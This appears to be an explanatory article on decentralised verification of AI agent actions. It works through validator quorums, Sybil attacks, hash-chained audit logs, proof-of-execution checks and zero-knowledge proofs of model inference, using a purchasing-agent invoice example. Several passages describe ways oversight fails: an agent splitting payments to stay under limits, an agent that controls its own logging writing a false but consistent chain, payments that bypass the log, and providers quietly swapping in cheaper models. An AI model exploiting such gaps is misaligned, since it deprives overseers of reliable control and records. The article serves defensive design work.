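# Decentralised verification of AI actions: validator networks and cryptographic checks

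## What decentralised verification of AI actions is

In decentralised verification of AI actions, several independent parties check what an AI system did, or anyone can check it using cryptographic evidence, so nobody has to trust a single authority. Interest in it has grown with AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task, call other software and act for someone, sometimes by spending money. Most of the tools are older than agents and come from research on unreliable computers, outsourced computation and digital cash.

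Take a company whose purchasing agent pays a supplier's invoice for $50,000. The company has given the agent a written rule: suppliers must be on an approved list, and payments must stay below $60,000. The agent's model runs on an AI provider's servers, so the company sees the decision and never the computation behind it. Afterwards the finance director, the bank or an insurer may ask whether everything was in order. To answer, someone has to pin down a claim, meaning the exact statement about the action that is up for checking. There are at least four candidates:

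- The model claim: a particular version of a particular model produced the decision to pay. A provider could save money by quietly running a cheaper one.
- The record claim: the record of the action is complete, and nobody has altered it since.
- The rule claim: the payment kept the written rule.
- The judgement claim: paying was a sensible thing to do. An invoice can come from an approved supplier, stay under the limit and still charge twice for one delivery.

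Engineers can often turn the model, record and rule claims into mechanical checks. The rule claim is the easiest, since it takes one lookup in a list and one comparison of two numbers. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, relies on rules being mechanically checkable. Its policy check is deterministic, so the same recorded inputs always give the same decision, and an outsider can repeat the check from the log. But a check that runs correctly can still approve a payment to a thief if the approved list is corrupt, for example because someone bribed a clerk to add a shell company to it.

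The judgement claim has no such procedure. Whether $50,000 was a fair price depends on the market and on what the company needed, and competent reviewers can disagree about both. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives such questions to a panel of AI validators. Each has a registered identity, an underlying model, a role such as compliance officer or cost optimiser, a weight that reflects its expertise and past reliability, and a key for signing its answer. The panel produces a count of the validators' opinions, which may well be useful but is not a proof.

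### One checker or many

The simplest arrangement is one trusted checker, such as an AI provider that vouches for its model, an auditor who reviews the payments, or a regulator that inspects the company. This is cheap and probably enough for many purchases. In the longer version of a paper he first circulated in 2018, the economist Eric Budish points out that trust grounded in law has economies of scale. Once a society or firm has paid the fixed cost of credible deterrence, that deterrence supports trust across many transactions at little or no extra cost for each. A network of checkers must repeat some work for every payment.

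A system with a single checker is exposed to that checker's failings. The checker might misread the supplier list, with no second checker to catch the mistake. It might have an interest in the answer, as when a provider vouches for its own model or an auditor wants the company's business next year. It can assure the bank by letter that the right model ran but keep its evidence secret, so the bank cannot test the claim. If the checker has an outage, the invoice is left either unpaid or unchecked. In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, Satoshi Nakamoto similarly objected to digital cash with a central mint because the fate of the whole money system would depend on the company running the mint.

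The alternative is to have several validators, parties that each check the claim and sign a verdict on it. This helps only to the extent that they fail separately. Seven validators that consult the same corrupted supplier list will approve the same bad payment, and seven validators run by one operator, a single person or company, on its own servers are closer to one independent check than to seven. Separately written software can also share errors. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a second program that shares no policy code with the first re-checks what agents did. The paper claims that this reduces shared errors, but expressly disclaims independence from the written specification that both programs follow.

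Networks can also end up relying on trusted authorities. Agents on the open internet advertise their skills in "agent cards", but these are the agents' own claims, so somebody has to vouch for them. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), many of the ways to make reputation systems practical amount to establishing trusted authorities, which the network was meant to avoid.

### The basic concepts, applied to the invoice

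A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one digit of the payment record, from $50,000 to $80,000, gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. So the company can publish the hash of the record on the day of the payment. A year later, an auditor can hash the record that the company hands over, and if the result differs from the published hash, the record has changed.

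Publishing the hash is a simple form of commitment, a short value that binds its author to some data without necessarily revealing it. A bare hash does not always hide the data. If the record contained only a supplier's name and a round sum, a competitor could hash every plausible combination until one matched. The usual fix is to add a long secret random number *r* and publish H(record, *r*), showing *r* only to those entitled to check. An AI provider can commit in much the same way to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. A commitment makes later changes to the data detectable, but it does not show that the data is true. It also cannot reveal a second payment that nobody recorded, which is why completeness is the hard part of verifying the record.

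A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The provider uses its private key to sign the statement that its model approved this invoice, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the key holder signed the statement and that it has not changed since. The statement may still be false, but the provider can't easily deny having made it.

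Hashes and signatures give more protection when many parties keep copies of the same list of them and agree on its order, as in a shared ledger. In Nakamoto's version, each block of entries includes the hash of the previous block, so anyone who changes the invoice's entry must also rewrite every later block, and the result won't match the other copies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses a ledger that records the outcomes of each agent's tasks and whether it stayed within its constraints, with tight payment caps for agents that have earned little trust. Under that scheme, a year of payments without problems might raise the purchasing agent's $60,000 limit. However, an agent can inflate its record by taking only simple, low-risk jobs.

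Cryptographic checks involve a prover, which ran the computation and must supply evidence of it, and a verifier, which examines the evidence. For the model claim, the provider is the prover and the bank could be the verifier. This arrangement is useful when checking the computation takes far less work than running it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) compares it to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. In that design, an agent must attach a proof to every call it makes, and a software gate, the Airlock, carries out the call only if the proof is correct. For the invoice, the agent would submit the payment with a proof that the supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit. If the proof fails, the payment does not go through and the agent receives the reason.

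A check is sound if a false claim has a negligible chance of passing it, or a chance that its designers can state. Suppose the provider sometimes swaps in a cheaper model, and an auditor re-runs a random 5% of payments and detects every swap among them. A single false claim has a 95% chance of escaping, but the chance that a hundred all escape is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The spot check therefore protects fairly well against repeated cheating but hardly at all against a single $50,000 fraud. Cryptographic proof systems aim to make the chance of escape negligible for every false claim.

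With many validators, some will fail. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including maliciously. A validator that signs "approved" for the bank and "rejected" for the company does more damage than one that crashes and goes silent, because the bank and the company may then act on opposite verdicts. Designers therefore set a quorum, the number of validators that must agree for a verdict to count. For example, the bank might release the $50,000 only if it has five signatures out of seven. *Asymmetric distributed trust*, from the Bern research group Cryptobern, describes the usual assumption as trust "by numbers". Any F of the N participants may misbehave, and the protocols typically still reach agreement as long as F < N/3, which allows for two bad validators out of seven.

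This arithmetic assumes that the seven validators are seven separate parties. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. If registration is free, a fraudulent supplier can register a thousand validators and outvote everyone else. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address for this reason and tied votes to computing power, which costs money.

Registries for AI agents have the same problem. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, lets anyone register an agent or leave feedback about one. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose data now run to 1 September 2026, counted 505,567 feedback entries from only 21,872 addresses. On the Gnosis chain, a single address had written all the feedback. This does not show fraud in any particular case, but a company that saw plenty of feedback about a supplier's agent would not know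 how few people had written it.

Shen and colleagues want identities to cost something, such as a deposit. In validator networks, this deposit is called the stake, and taking it from a validator found to have misbehaved is called slashing. The stake must be large enough to outweigh a bribe, which requires a separate calculation. Slashing works well for the rule claim because, if a validator wrongly signs that an $80,000 payment kept within the limit, anybody can redo the comparison and show the fault. It works badly for the judgement claim because no computation can show that "this was a sensible purchase" was a false verdict. A network that slashes whoever disagrees with the majority will punish honest dissent along with carelessness.

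### Where the ideas came from

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor among them if it sends inconsistent information to the others. Engineers had generally assumed that they could. Tolerating *n* such faults takes 3*n* + 1 processors in general, or 2*n* + 1 with digital signatures. Lamport says the main reason for writing *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) was to give the problem a memorable name.

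In that paper Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Essentially the same problem can arise with three validators. Suppose validator A tells B to approve the invoice, but validator C tells B that A told C to reject it. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent two different messages, and exchanging more unsigned messages will not settle it. If messages are signed, C cannot forge one from A. If C then produces a "reject" signed by A, B has two contradictory statements signed by A and knows that A is at fault. With unforgeable messages, the honest parties can agree on what A sent however many traitors there are, though a majority vote on whether to pay still needs an honest majority.

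"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also requires that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a "bad plan". It does not formalise this requirement, which is hard to do because it would mean defining a bad plan. Instead, it relies on a robust vote. A few traitors can tip a majority only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice can be called bad. This is reasonable when each general observes the enemy independently. It is less reassuring for a panel of AI validators built on similar models, which may all misjudge the invoice in the same direction, and the judgement claim has the same difficulty.

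A second line of research examined how a weak computer can check an answer from a strong one. SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent identical pieces of work to at least two machines and accepted a result once enough of them, often two, agreed. Theorists wanted to use only one machine, which would return a proof with its answer. László Babai and colleagues published work on checking computations in 1991. In 2010, Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formally defined verifiable computing, including the requirement that checking an answer take much less work than recomputing it. Most early constructions required far too much computation to be practical.

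Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, proposed a method between replication and proof, now known as refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to several servers. If two servers start from the same state but return different answers, their computations must first diverge at some step. The servers commit to their intermediate states with hashes, and a referee finds that step by binary search, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The referee then re-runs only that step to see which server was wrong. So if one server returns "pay" and another "refuse", the bank can resolve the dispute without being able to run the model itself. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a protocol that guarantees the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, and a working prototype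 for Windows programs on live cloud servers.

Public blockchains brought agreement among strangers out of the laboratory and into daily use. Slides from the University of Bern (2024) describe many theorems but no systems until 2000, many prototypes but no products until 2010, and deployment with cryptocurrencies after that. Blockchains also gave refereed delegation a new kind of referee. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* assigns the role to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, so the parties need not agree on a company to act as referee. Builders of agent systems now choose among these methods according to how much money is at risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004 as offering a range of checks, from client feedback for small tasks to stake-backed re-execution, cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation for large ones.

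### Three kinds of trust

All of these methods leave some trust in place. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave. In his essay *Trust Models*, he asks how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, and what happens if they don't. The lone auditor is "1 of 1". A liveness failure leaves the $50,000 stuck for a while, whereas a safety failure sends it to the wrong account. Most companies would put up with a good deal of delay to avoid sending money to the wrong account.

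Trust in mathematics and code is, in theory, what Buterin calls "0 of N". The bank can check a proof on its own computer without relying on any validator's opinion. One example is a zkSNARK, a short proof that can keep the model's weights hidden. But people wrote the checking software, and Buterin concedes that its correctness usually depends on a few of its many readers catching the bugs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that the parties still rely on the program that checks the proofs, the Airlock's published code, and whatever the tools report about the world. In the invoice example, the approved list is one of those reports.

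Other schemes need at least one honest challenger among N participants ("1 of N"). A result stands unless someone disputes it within a set period, the challenge window, and one valid objection overturns it. Buterin places this much closer to needing no honest participants than to needing an honest majority, which seems right provided someone is actually checking. Checking costs money and can seem pointless when cheating is rare, but without an honest challenger the guarantee is lost. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a version of refereed delegation for neural networks, if every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong answer.

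Hardware attestation is a statement about which code is running, signed by a key inside a chip. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists it with cryptographic proofs and fraud proofs as evidence that may accompany an agent's transaction. It fits decentralised verification less well because users have to trust the chip's maker, who becomes something like a single authority.

Trust in an honest majority, roughly "N/2 of N", is the most demanding of the three. Validator panels depend on it whenever they vote on matters that no one can recompute, such as the judgement claim or facts about the outside world. According to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin Issues Rare Warning About Blockchain Validators* (2025), Buterin has stressed that even a colluding majority of validators cannot make an invalid block valid, although it can manipulate outside systems that trust it. Five corrupt validators out of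 seven could persuade a bank that the supplier had delivered the goods, but not that $80,000 is below $60,000 if the bank does its own arithmetic.

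## Stating what is to be checked and recording it

The bank can run its own check only if it knows which numbers to compare, and the claim "the agent behaved" doesn't specify any. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim must fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard. Zhao adapts the approach from financial auditing, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. Fixing everything in advance also stops a company from picking whichever interpretation of its rule the records support.

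### From a wish to a precise condition

The purchasing agent's written rule requires an approved supplier and an amount below $60,000, which leaves room for argument. The agent could split a $100,000 invoice into two payments of $50,000. A fraudster could send an invoice in an approved supplier's name with a different bank account. The finance director could withdraw the agent's permission a minute before the payment goes out. A stranger could apply the following version of the rule to every payment the agent made in March 2026.

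| Part of the rule | Condition | Record that settles it | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The receiving account is on version 12 of the approved list | The list, whose hash the company published on 1 March, and the payment order | Purchasing department; bank |
| Amount | The agent's payments against the invoice add up to less than $60,000 | All payment orders that quote the invoice number | Bank |
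| Time | The bank received the order within the dates of the agent's permission | The bank's time stamp | Bank |
| Authority | The finance director had signed a permission naming this agent, supplier and invoice, and had not withdrawn it | The log of permissions | A separate authorisation server |

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes putting limits like these into a mandate that the user signs. In one example, an agent may buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from one vendor before a given date. A smart contract holds the money, checks each payment against the mandate and refuses any that falls outside it. Acharya assesses the design only by reasoning through possible attacks, and concedes that an agent can still spend badly within its limits.

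A claim about a whole month is easier to refute than to support. Under Zhao's decision rule, a single payment that broke the policy contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every payment and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the authorisation server has no record of a permission covering it. That contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot decide whether the claim holds. A chat confirmation could also fall short for the purchasing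 agent, because a finance director who types "fine" has not necessarily authorised a particular payment to a particular account.

### A log that shows tampering

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. As Zhao notes, the relevant article does not specify which records settle a given claim. Anyone with access to an ordinary log can also edit it. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the one before, much like the blocks in Nakamoto's ledger.

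*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) sets out a format of this kind, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard. Suppose the purchasing agent produces four entries, one each for reading the invoice, looking up the supplier, checking the limit and paying.

1. The logging software writes the first entry's number, session, type of action, tool, cost in cents and time, with an empty space for the previous hash. It arranges these seven fields in a fixed way and applies SHA-256 to get h₁.
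2. The second entry includes h₁, and its own hash is h₂. The third includes h₂ and the fourth includes h₃.
3. At the end of the session, the software joins h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ and hashes the result. This gives one fingerprint for the whole session.
4. The software signs the fingerprint with a private key.

An auditor starts at the first entry and recomputes each hash. If someone has deleted the third entry, the auditor computes the fourth entry's hash from h₂. The software computed h₄ from h₃, so the two results do not match, and the numbering also jumps from 2 to 4. If someone has swapped the second and third entries and renumbered them, the mismatch appears at the new second entry. A forger could recompute every later hash, since SHA-256 is public, but that would change the fingerprint, and the forger could not sign the new one without the private key.

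The auditor has to recompute the fingerprint from the entries and compare it with the signed one. Read literally, the two verification procedures in the draft omit this step. One recomputes the chain of entries, and the other checks the signature on a fingerprint stored in a separate file. Without it, somebody could drop the last entry, which is the payment itself, and still pass both procedures.

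A more serious problem for the invoice is that AIVS does not hash inputs or outputs, and the supplier's account number would be one of the inputs to the payment action. Anyone holding the file could replace the account number and every hash would still match. Stone excluded them so that companies could remove passwords and shorten long outputs without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, avoids the trade-off by hashing a digest of the content. The company can later erase the content, and the chain remains checkable.

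A company that holds its own signing key can still rewrite the whole log and sign it again. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), keeping a log "within the same trust domain" means that its keeper must still be trusted. The usual remedy is to publish the latest hash, or give it to an outsider, at regular intervals. *Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, describes how to do this on a blockchain with ERC-8263, a proposed standard that records a hash next to an agent's identifier. As with any published hash, anyone who has the original record can check it against the hash in the transaction. A match shows that someone had committed to the record by the date of the transaction, but the check is impossible if nobody kept a copy. The company can also still alter entries made since it last released a hash.

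AIVS is still a draft, not yet a standard, despite its name. Stone submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. The IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March, with no publication stream. The IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, treats the specification as a starting point for discussion.

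### Proof of Execution

A log can have perfect hashes and record a forbidden payment. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, therefore combine the log with the permission that the agent had and the information needed to retrace what it did. They describe an execution as three objects:

- The contract, C, fixes whom the agent acts for, what it may do, under which policy and between which dates. It also points to a list of withdrawn contracts. Here "contract" means a file of permissions, and its hash serves as its name.
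- The event stream, T, is a signed, hash-linked log. Each event also points to the events that led to it and, if it changes anything in the world, to the decision that allowed it.
- The replay context, R, holds the model and policy versions, tool descriptions, random seeds and captured inputs that someone would need to retrace the run.

Rhodes and Kang divide the work among separate components. A planner, which contains the AI model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses them, an effector carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder seals the events. If one component did all of this, the agent would in effect be approving and recording its own actions.

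A program can then check the finished execution. Apart from checking that the data is well formed, it tests five conditions, which Rhodes and Kang call invariants:

1. The run begins with a signed approval under a contract that is in date and that nobody has withdrawn.
2. Every action with an effect follows a signed gateway approval and stays within its scope.
3. No effect follows a refusal on the same branch of events.
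4. The hashes, signatures and order of events are intact.
5. The declared versions and captured inputs match the hashes in the events.

For example, if the gateway refuses an $80,000 payment and the recorder seals the refusal, a later payment event on the same branch violates the third invariant. The gateway issues a signed certificate only if the execution passes every check.

The proof that these checks are sound depends on seven assumptions, which Rhodes and Kang list separately. Two are cryptographic: nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. Two concern trusted components, namely a single logical gateway with an uncompromised key and a recorder that keeps its key safe. The remaining three depend on how well the company runs the system. Every effect must reach the event stream, the software must declare every input that influenced it, and the recorder's clock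 must never run backwards. Rhodes and Kang give these three their own probabilities of failure, so that an attacker's chance of getting a bad execution past the checks is at most

negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

where ε_tc is the chance that an effect escapes the event stream, and the other two terms cover undeclared inputs and clock errors. If there is a 1% chance that a payment escapes the recorder, the bound cannot fall below 1%, however strong the signatures are. This seems a more honest way to present a security result than burying the operational assumptions in a footnote.

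Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, built a prototype that runs on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which hardly matters for a bank transfer. They also injected two kinds of attack, with 10,000 trials of each: writes that skipped the gateway, and events that had been altered, reordered or deleted. The program rejected all of them and accepted every untouched trace. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this shows that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, since the injected traces broke the rules that the program checks. The writes that skipped the gateway still appeared in the trace, so the trials did not test whether the program could catch a write that left no event.

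### Payments that never reach the log

Hashes protect only what someone wrote down, so four entries can be intact even if nobody logged a fifth payment. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines a tamper-evident log with blockchain anchoring, explicitly states that completeness is not one of its goals. Stone claims completeness for AIVS in the sense that nobody has inserted or deleted entries in the finished chain. He warns that an agent that controls its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start.

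One way to narrow the gap is to control who can pay. If the purchasing agent knows the bank password, it can pay without making an entry. The password can instead be given only to the effector, which must obtain the recorder's signed acknowledgement of an entry before it sends any order to the bank. Rhodes and Kang prove that every payment then has an earlier entry, as long as no other credentials can make payments and the recorder's signing key is safe. *aiAuthZ* similarly keeps keys and policy out of the software that runs the agent.

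The gap reopens if a password leaks, an employee has a separate login, or the company forgets to include a second bank account. The log will also contain a payment that never happened if the effector crashes after the acknowledgement but before it contacts the bank.

The company should therefore compare its log with a record that the agent does not write. For payments, the bank statement already provides one. Zhao requires checking in both directions. A payment on the statement with no log entry has bypassed the log, while a logged payment that is missing from the statement either failed or was invented. This works only for accounts the auditor knows about, and no comparison can rule out an action that avoided every record.

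*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a more general version of the bank statement. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can find the receipts without help from the agent or the company running it. If the bank issued such receipts, a compromised purchasing agent could not hide a payment by editing its own log. Figuera analyses the protocol's security and measures the speed of its cryptographic operations. The protocol's usefulness will depend on whether banks and other services agree to issue receipts, because a missing receipt proves little if the service never issues them.

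### Attaching a proof to the payment

Logs are mostly useful after money has already been lost. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an action should come with a proof that it satisfies the rule before anyone executes it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes a similar approach, but Gabbay focuses on translating a rule written in logic into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false.

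Gabbay writes "*x* equals *y*" as (*x* − *y*)², which is zero only when they are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if they all are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. A range check gives 0 if a number is within the limit and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the approved suppliers have the numbers 17, 42 and 58. For a payment of *a* dollars to supplier *s*, the supplier and amount conditions become

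F(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − 17)² (*s* − 42)² (*s* − 58)² + B(*a*)

where B(*a*) is 0 if *a* is below 60,000 and 1 otherwise. Paying $50,000 to supplier 42 gives 0, so the payment passes. Paying the same amount to supplier 43 gives 26² × 1² × 15² = 152,100, and paying $80,000 to supplier 42 gives 1, so both fail. The conditions on time and authority would add further terms to the sum.

The agent sends the payment with a certificate that contains a succinct proof and identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the proof system. The bank can check the proof quickly without seeing private data such as the supplier list. However, the proof establishes only that some private data exists for which the arithmetic comes to zero. If nothing ties that data to the company's real list, a dishonest prover could invent a list that includes the fraudulent supplier. The public data should therefore include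 a commitment to the real list.

Gabbay uses invoice approval as an example of what agents now do, but he reports no implementation of it. The remaining work includes testing the compiler that translates the rules and measuring how long the proofs take. Even a finished system would prove only what someone had written into the formal rule. If the company forgot to include a rule that adds up payments against the same invoice, two payments of $50,000 would each have a valid certificate.

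A proof showing only that a $50,000 payment to supplier 42 satisfies the rule would still be valid if someone submitted it again the next day. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) addresses this by binding each proof to one request. The public statement contains the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, the time and a nonce (a number used only once). Changing any of these makes the proof fail. The gateway records each nonce it accepts and refuses to accept it again, so nobody can reuse the proof.

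Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype of part of this design. The prototype ties the proof to an agent and a committed plan, keeps the agent's private attributes hidden, and relies on the gateway to refuse repeats. It does not yet include the policy version in the public statement or bind the proof to the context. In 20 runs, making a proof took about 0.35 seconds on average and checking it 0.31 seconds, including program startup. That would be fast enough for invoices, but the rule was small (531 arithmetic constraints), and nobody independent has audited the circuit that encodes it.

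The payment made may also differ from the one authorised. The gateway could accept a proof for supplier 42, and compromised software could then send the money elsewhere. Or the company could remove the supplier from its list between the check and the transfer. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem that no authorisation proof can solve alone, and suggest hardware attestation or receipts from the point of execution. Acharya's smart contract avoids much of the difficulty because the program that checks the mandate also moves the money. For an ordinary transfer, the bank would have to compare the proof with the exact order it is about to carry out.

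### The delivery note

The invoice comes with a delivery note stating that 200 office chairs arrived on 3 March. Suppose the company adds a condition that the agent may pay only for delivered goods. A hash and a signature can show that the note is unchanged and whose key signed it, and the certificate can prove that the quantity on the note matches the invoice, but none of these checks establishes that the chairs were delivered. This is an example of the oracle problem, which arises because a system that can check only computations and signatures has no direct way to obtain true facts about the outside world. Replaying the run under Rhodes and Kang's scheme would not expose a forged note either, because the replay reads the same captured note and arrives at the same payment.

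The agent could look for supporting evidence on the courier's tracking page. AIVS includes a small format for this, AIVS-Micro. A scanning program signs the page's address, a hash of its content, the time, a hash of the scanner's own code and where the scan took place, all in about 200 bytes. If the courier later changes the page, anyone who kept a copy of the original can show that it matches the signed hash, which is useful in a dispute about what the agent saw when it paid.

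But the signature is the scanner's, not the courier's. A third party can verify only that the holder of the scanner's key signed a statement about the page's state at a given time. Stone goes too far in writing that the third party can verify the state itself. AIVS has no external check on the time and no built-in way to establish who owns the key. A supplier that ran the scanner could sign a page that the courier never published.

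Signed data from the courier would be stronger evidence. Under Figuera's scheme, the courier's system could sign a receipt for the agent's query, so a dishonest supplier would need the courier's key or cooperation to forge one. But the signature would only authenticate an entry in the courier's database. The driver might still have scanned the wrong pallet, or the boxes might be empty.

To check the chairs themselves, the company has to rely on someone who was there, preferably someone who doesn't benefit from the supplier being paid. Accountants have long compared the purchase order, the warehouse's receipt and the invoice before paying. If the warehouse clerk is working with the supplier, all three documents will match and the payment will pass every check in this chain. A second person's count at the loading bay would be separate evidence.

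## Proving mathematically which model gave an answer

A second count at the loading bay would help with the chairs, but it wouldn't show which model gave the answer. The AI provider can sign a log entry naming its best model, and the signature is just as valid if a cheaper model did the work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a provider could save money. It could send some requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights with fewer bits, skip layers, cut off the beginning of a long prompt, or return an old answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text is unlikely to notice if this happens occasionally.

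A proof of inference gives the customer evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's word. Inference means running a trained model on an input. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply showing that a model with those weights produces it from the given prompt. The customer can check this zero-knowledge proof without seeing the weights. Early in 2026, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still regarded such proofs as infeasible for large models. By November, Anthropic had a prototype that worked on a 400-billion-parameter model, although only for short texts and at a high cost.

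### From weights to integers

Proof systems use a polynomial commitment to the weights rather than an ordinary hash, because the bank would need the whole file to check anything against a hash. The prover treats the weights as the values of a polynomial at a fixed set of points and publishes a short value that binds the prover to that polynomial. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that it is correct, while keeping the rest secret.

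The developers then have to rewrite the model's arithmetic. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, for which addition and multiplication are exact. So the developers convert each number in the model to an integer with a scale. At a scale of 1/100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440 at a scale of 1/10,000, which the model has to divide by 100 and round to get 44 at the original scale. Without this step, the numbers would grow at every layer until they exceeded the prime and wrapped around.

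### A sum-check by hand

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of products of weights and inputs. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum is correct while the verifier does very little of the adding.

Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5, 3, 4 and 2. The prover claims that the sum of the products is 5 + 6 + 12 + 8 = 31. Number the four positions with two bits, *a* and *b*, as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Then the functions

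W(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + *b*

X(*a*, *b*) = 5 − *a* − 2*b*

give the right weight and the right input at each position. They also have values at points like (3,2), where there is no weight or input, and the protocol makes use of these extra values.

1. The prover adds up the products over *b* only and leaves *a* as a variable. It sends S₁(*a*) = 11 + 13*a* − 4*a*².
2. The verifier checks that S₁(0) + S₁(1) = 11 + 20 = 31. It then picks a random number, say 3, calculates S₁(3) = 14, and sends the 3 to the prover.
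3. The prover sets *a* to 3 and sends S₂(*b*) = W(3, *b*) × X(3, *b*) = 14 − 12*b* − 2*b*².
4. The verifier checks that S₂(0) + S₂(1) = 14 + 0 = 14. It picks another random number, say 2, and calculates S₂(2) = −18.
5. The prover opens the commitment to show that W(3,2) = 9. The verifier works out from the inputs that X(3,2) = −2. Since 9 × (−2) = −18, it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 32. The true S₁ adds up to 31, so the prover has to send a false polynomial, such as 11 + 14*a* − 4*a*². This adds up to 32, but at *a* = 3 it gives 17 instead of 14. The prover then needs a false S₂ that adds up to 17, such as 14 − 9*b* − 2*b*², which gives −12 at *b* = 2. The commitment still yields −18, so the verifier rejects the claim.

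The prover's false claim could have gone undetected if the first random number had been 0, where the true and false versions of S₁ are equal. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance of a false claim going undetected in any one round is at most 2 divided by the number of values the verifier chooses from. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, so if the verifier chooses from 2^128 values, the overall chance of a false claim going undetected is at most 26 in 2^128.

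With four products the protocol saves nothing, but the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the sum. The verifier can also combine all the entries of a matrix product using random coefficients, so that one sum-check covers the whole matrix. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which introduces a system called ZK-DeepSeek, illustrates how much a construction designed for matrices can save. Multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *b* matrix takes *anb* multiplications, but the number of constraints in the proof grows only as *an* + *nb*. For 1,024 tokens and a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 million constraints, compared with 25.6 billion multiplications.

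The verifier knew all the inputs in the example, but with a real model it knows only the prompt and the reply, not the inputs to the later layers. The proof can therefore work backwards from the final scores, reducing each claim about a layer's output to a claim about the output of the layer before, until the claim is about the prompt, which the verifier knows. S₁ and S₂ would leak information about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with a random polynomial that the prover committed to beforehand.

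### Lookup tables for everything else

Sum-checks suit addition and multiplication, but models also use other operations, such as exponentials, rounding, and activation functions, which set how strongly each unit in a layer responds. ReLU, a simple activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When the values are small integers, the prover can show that each pair of input and output appears in a public table instead of calculating such a function inside the proof.

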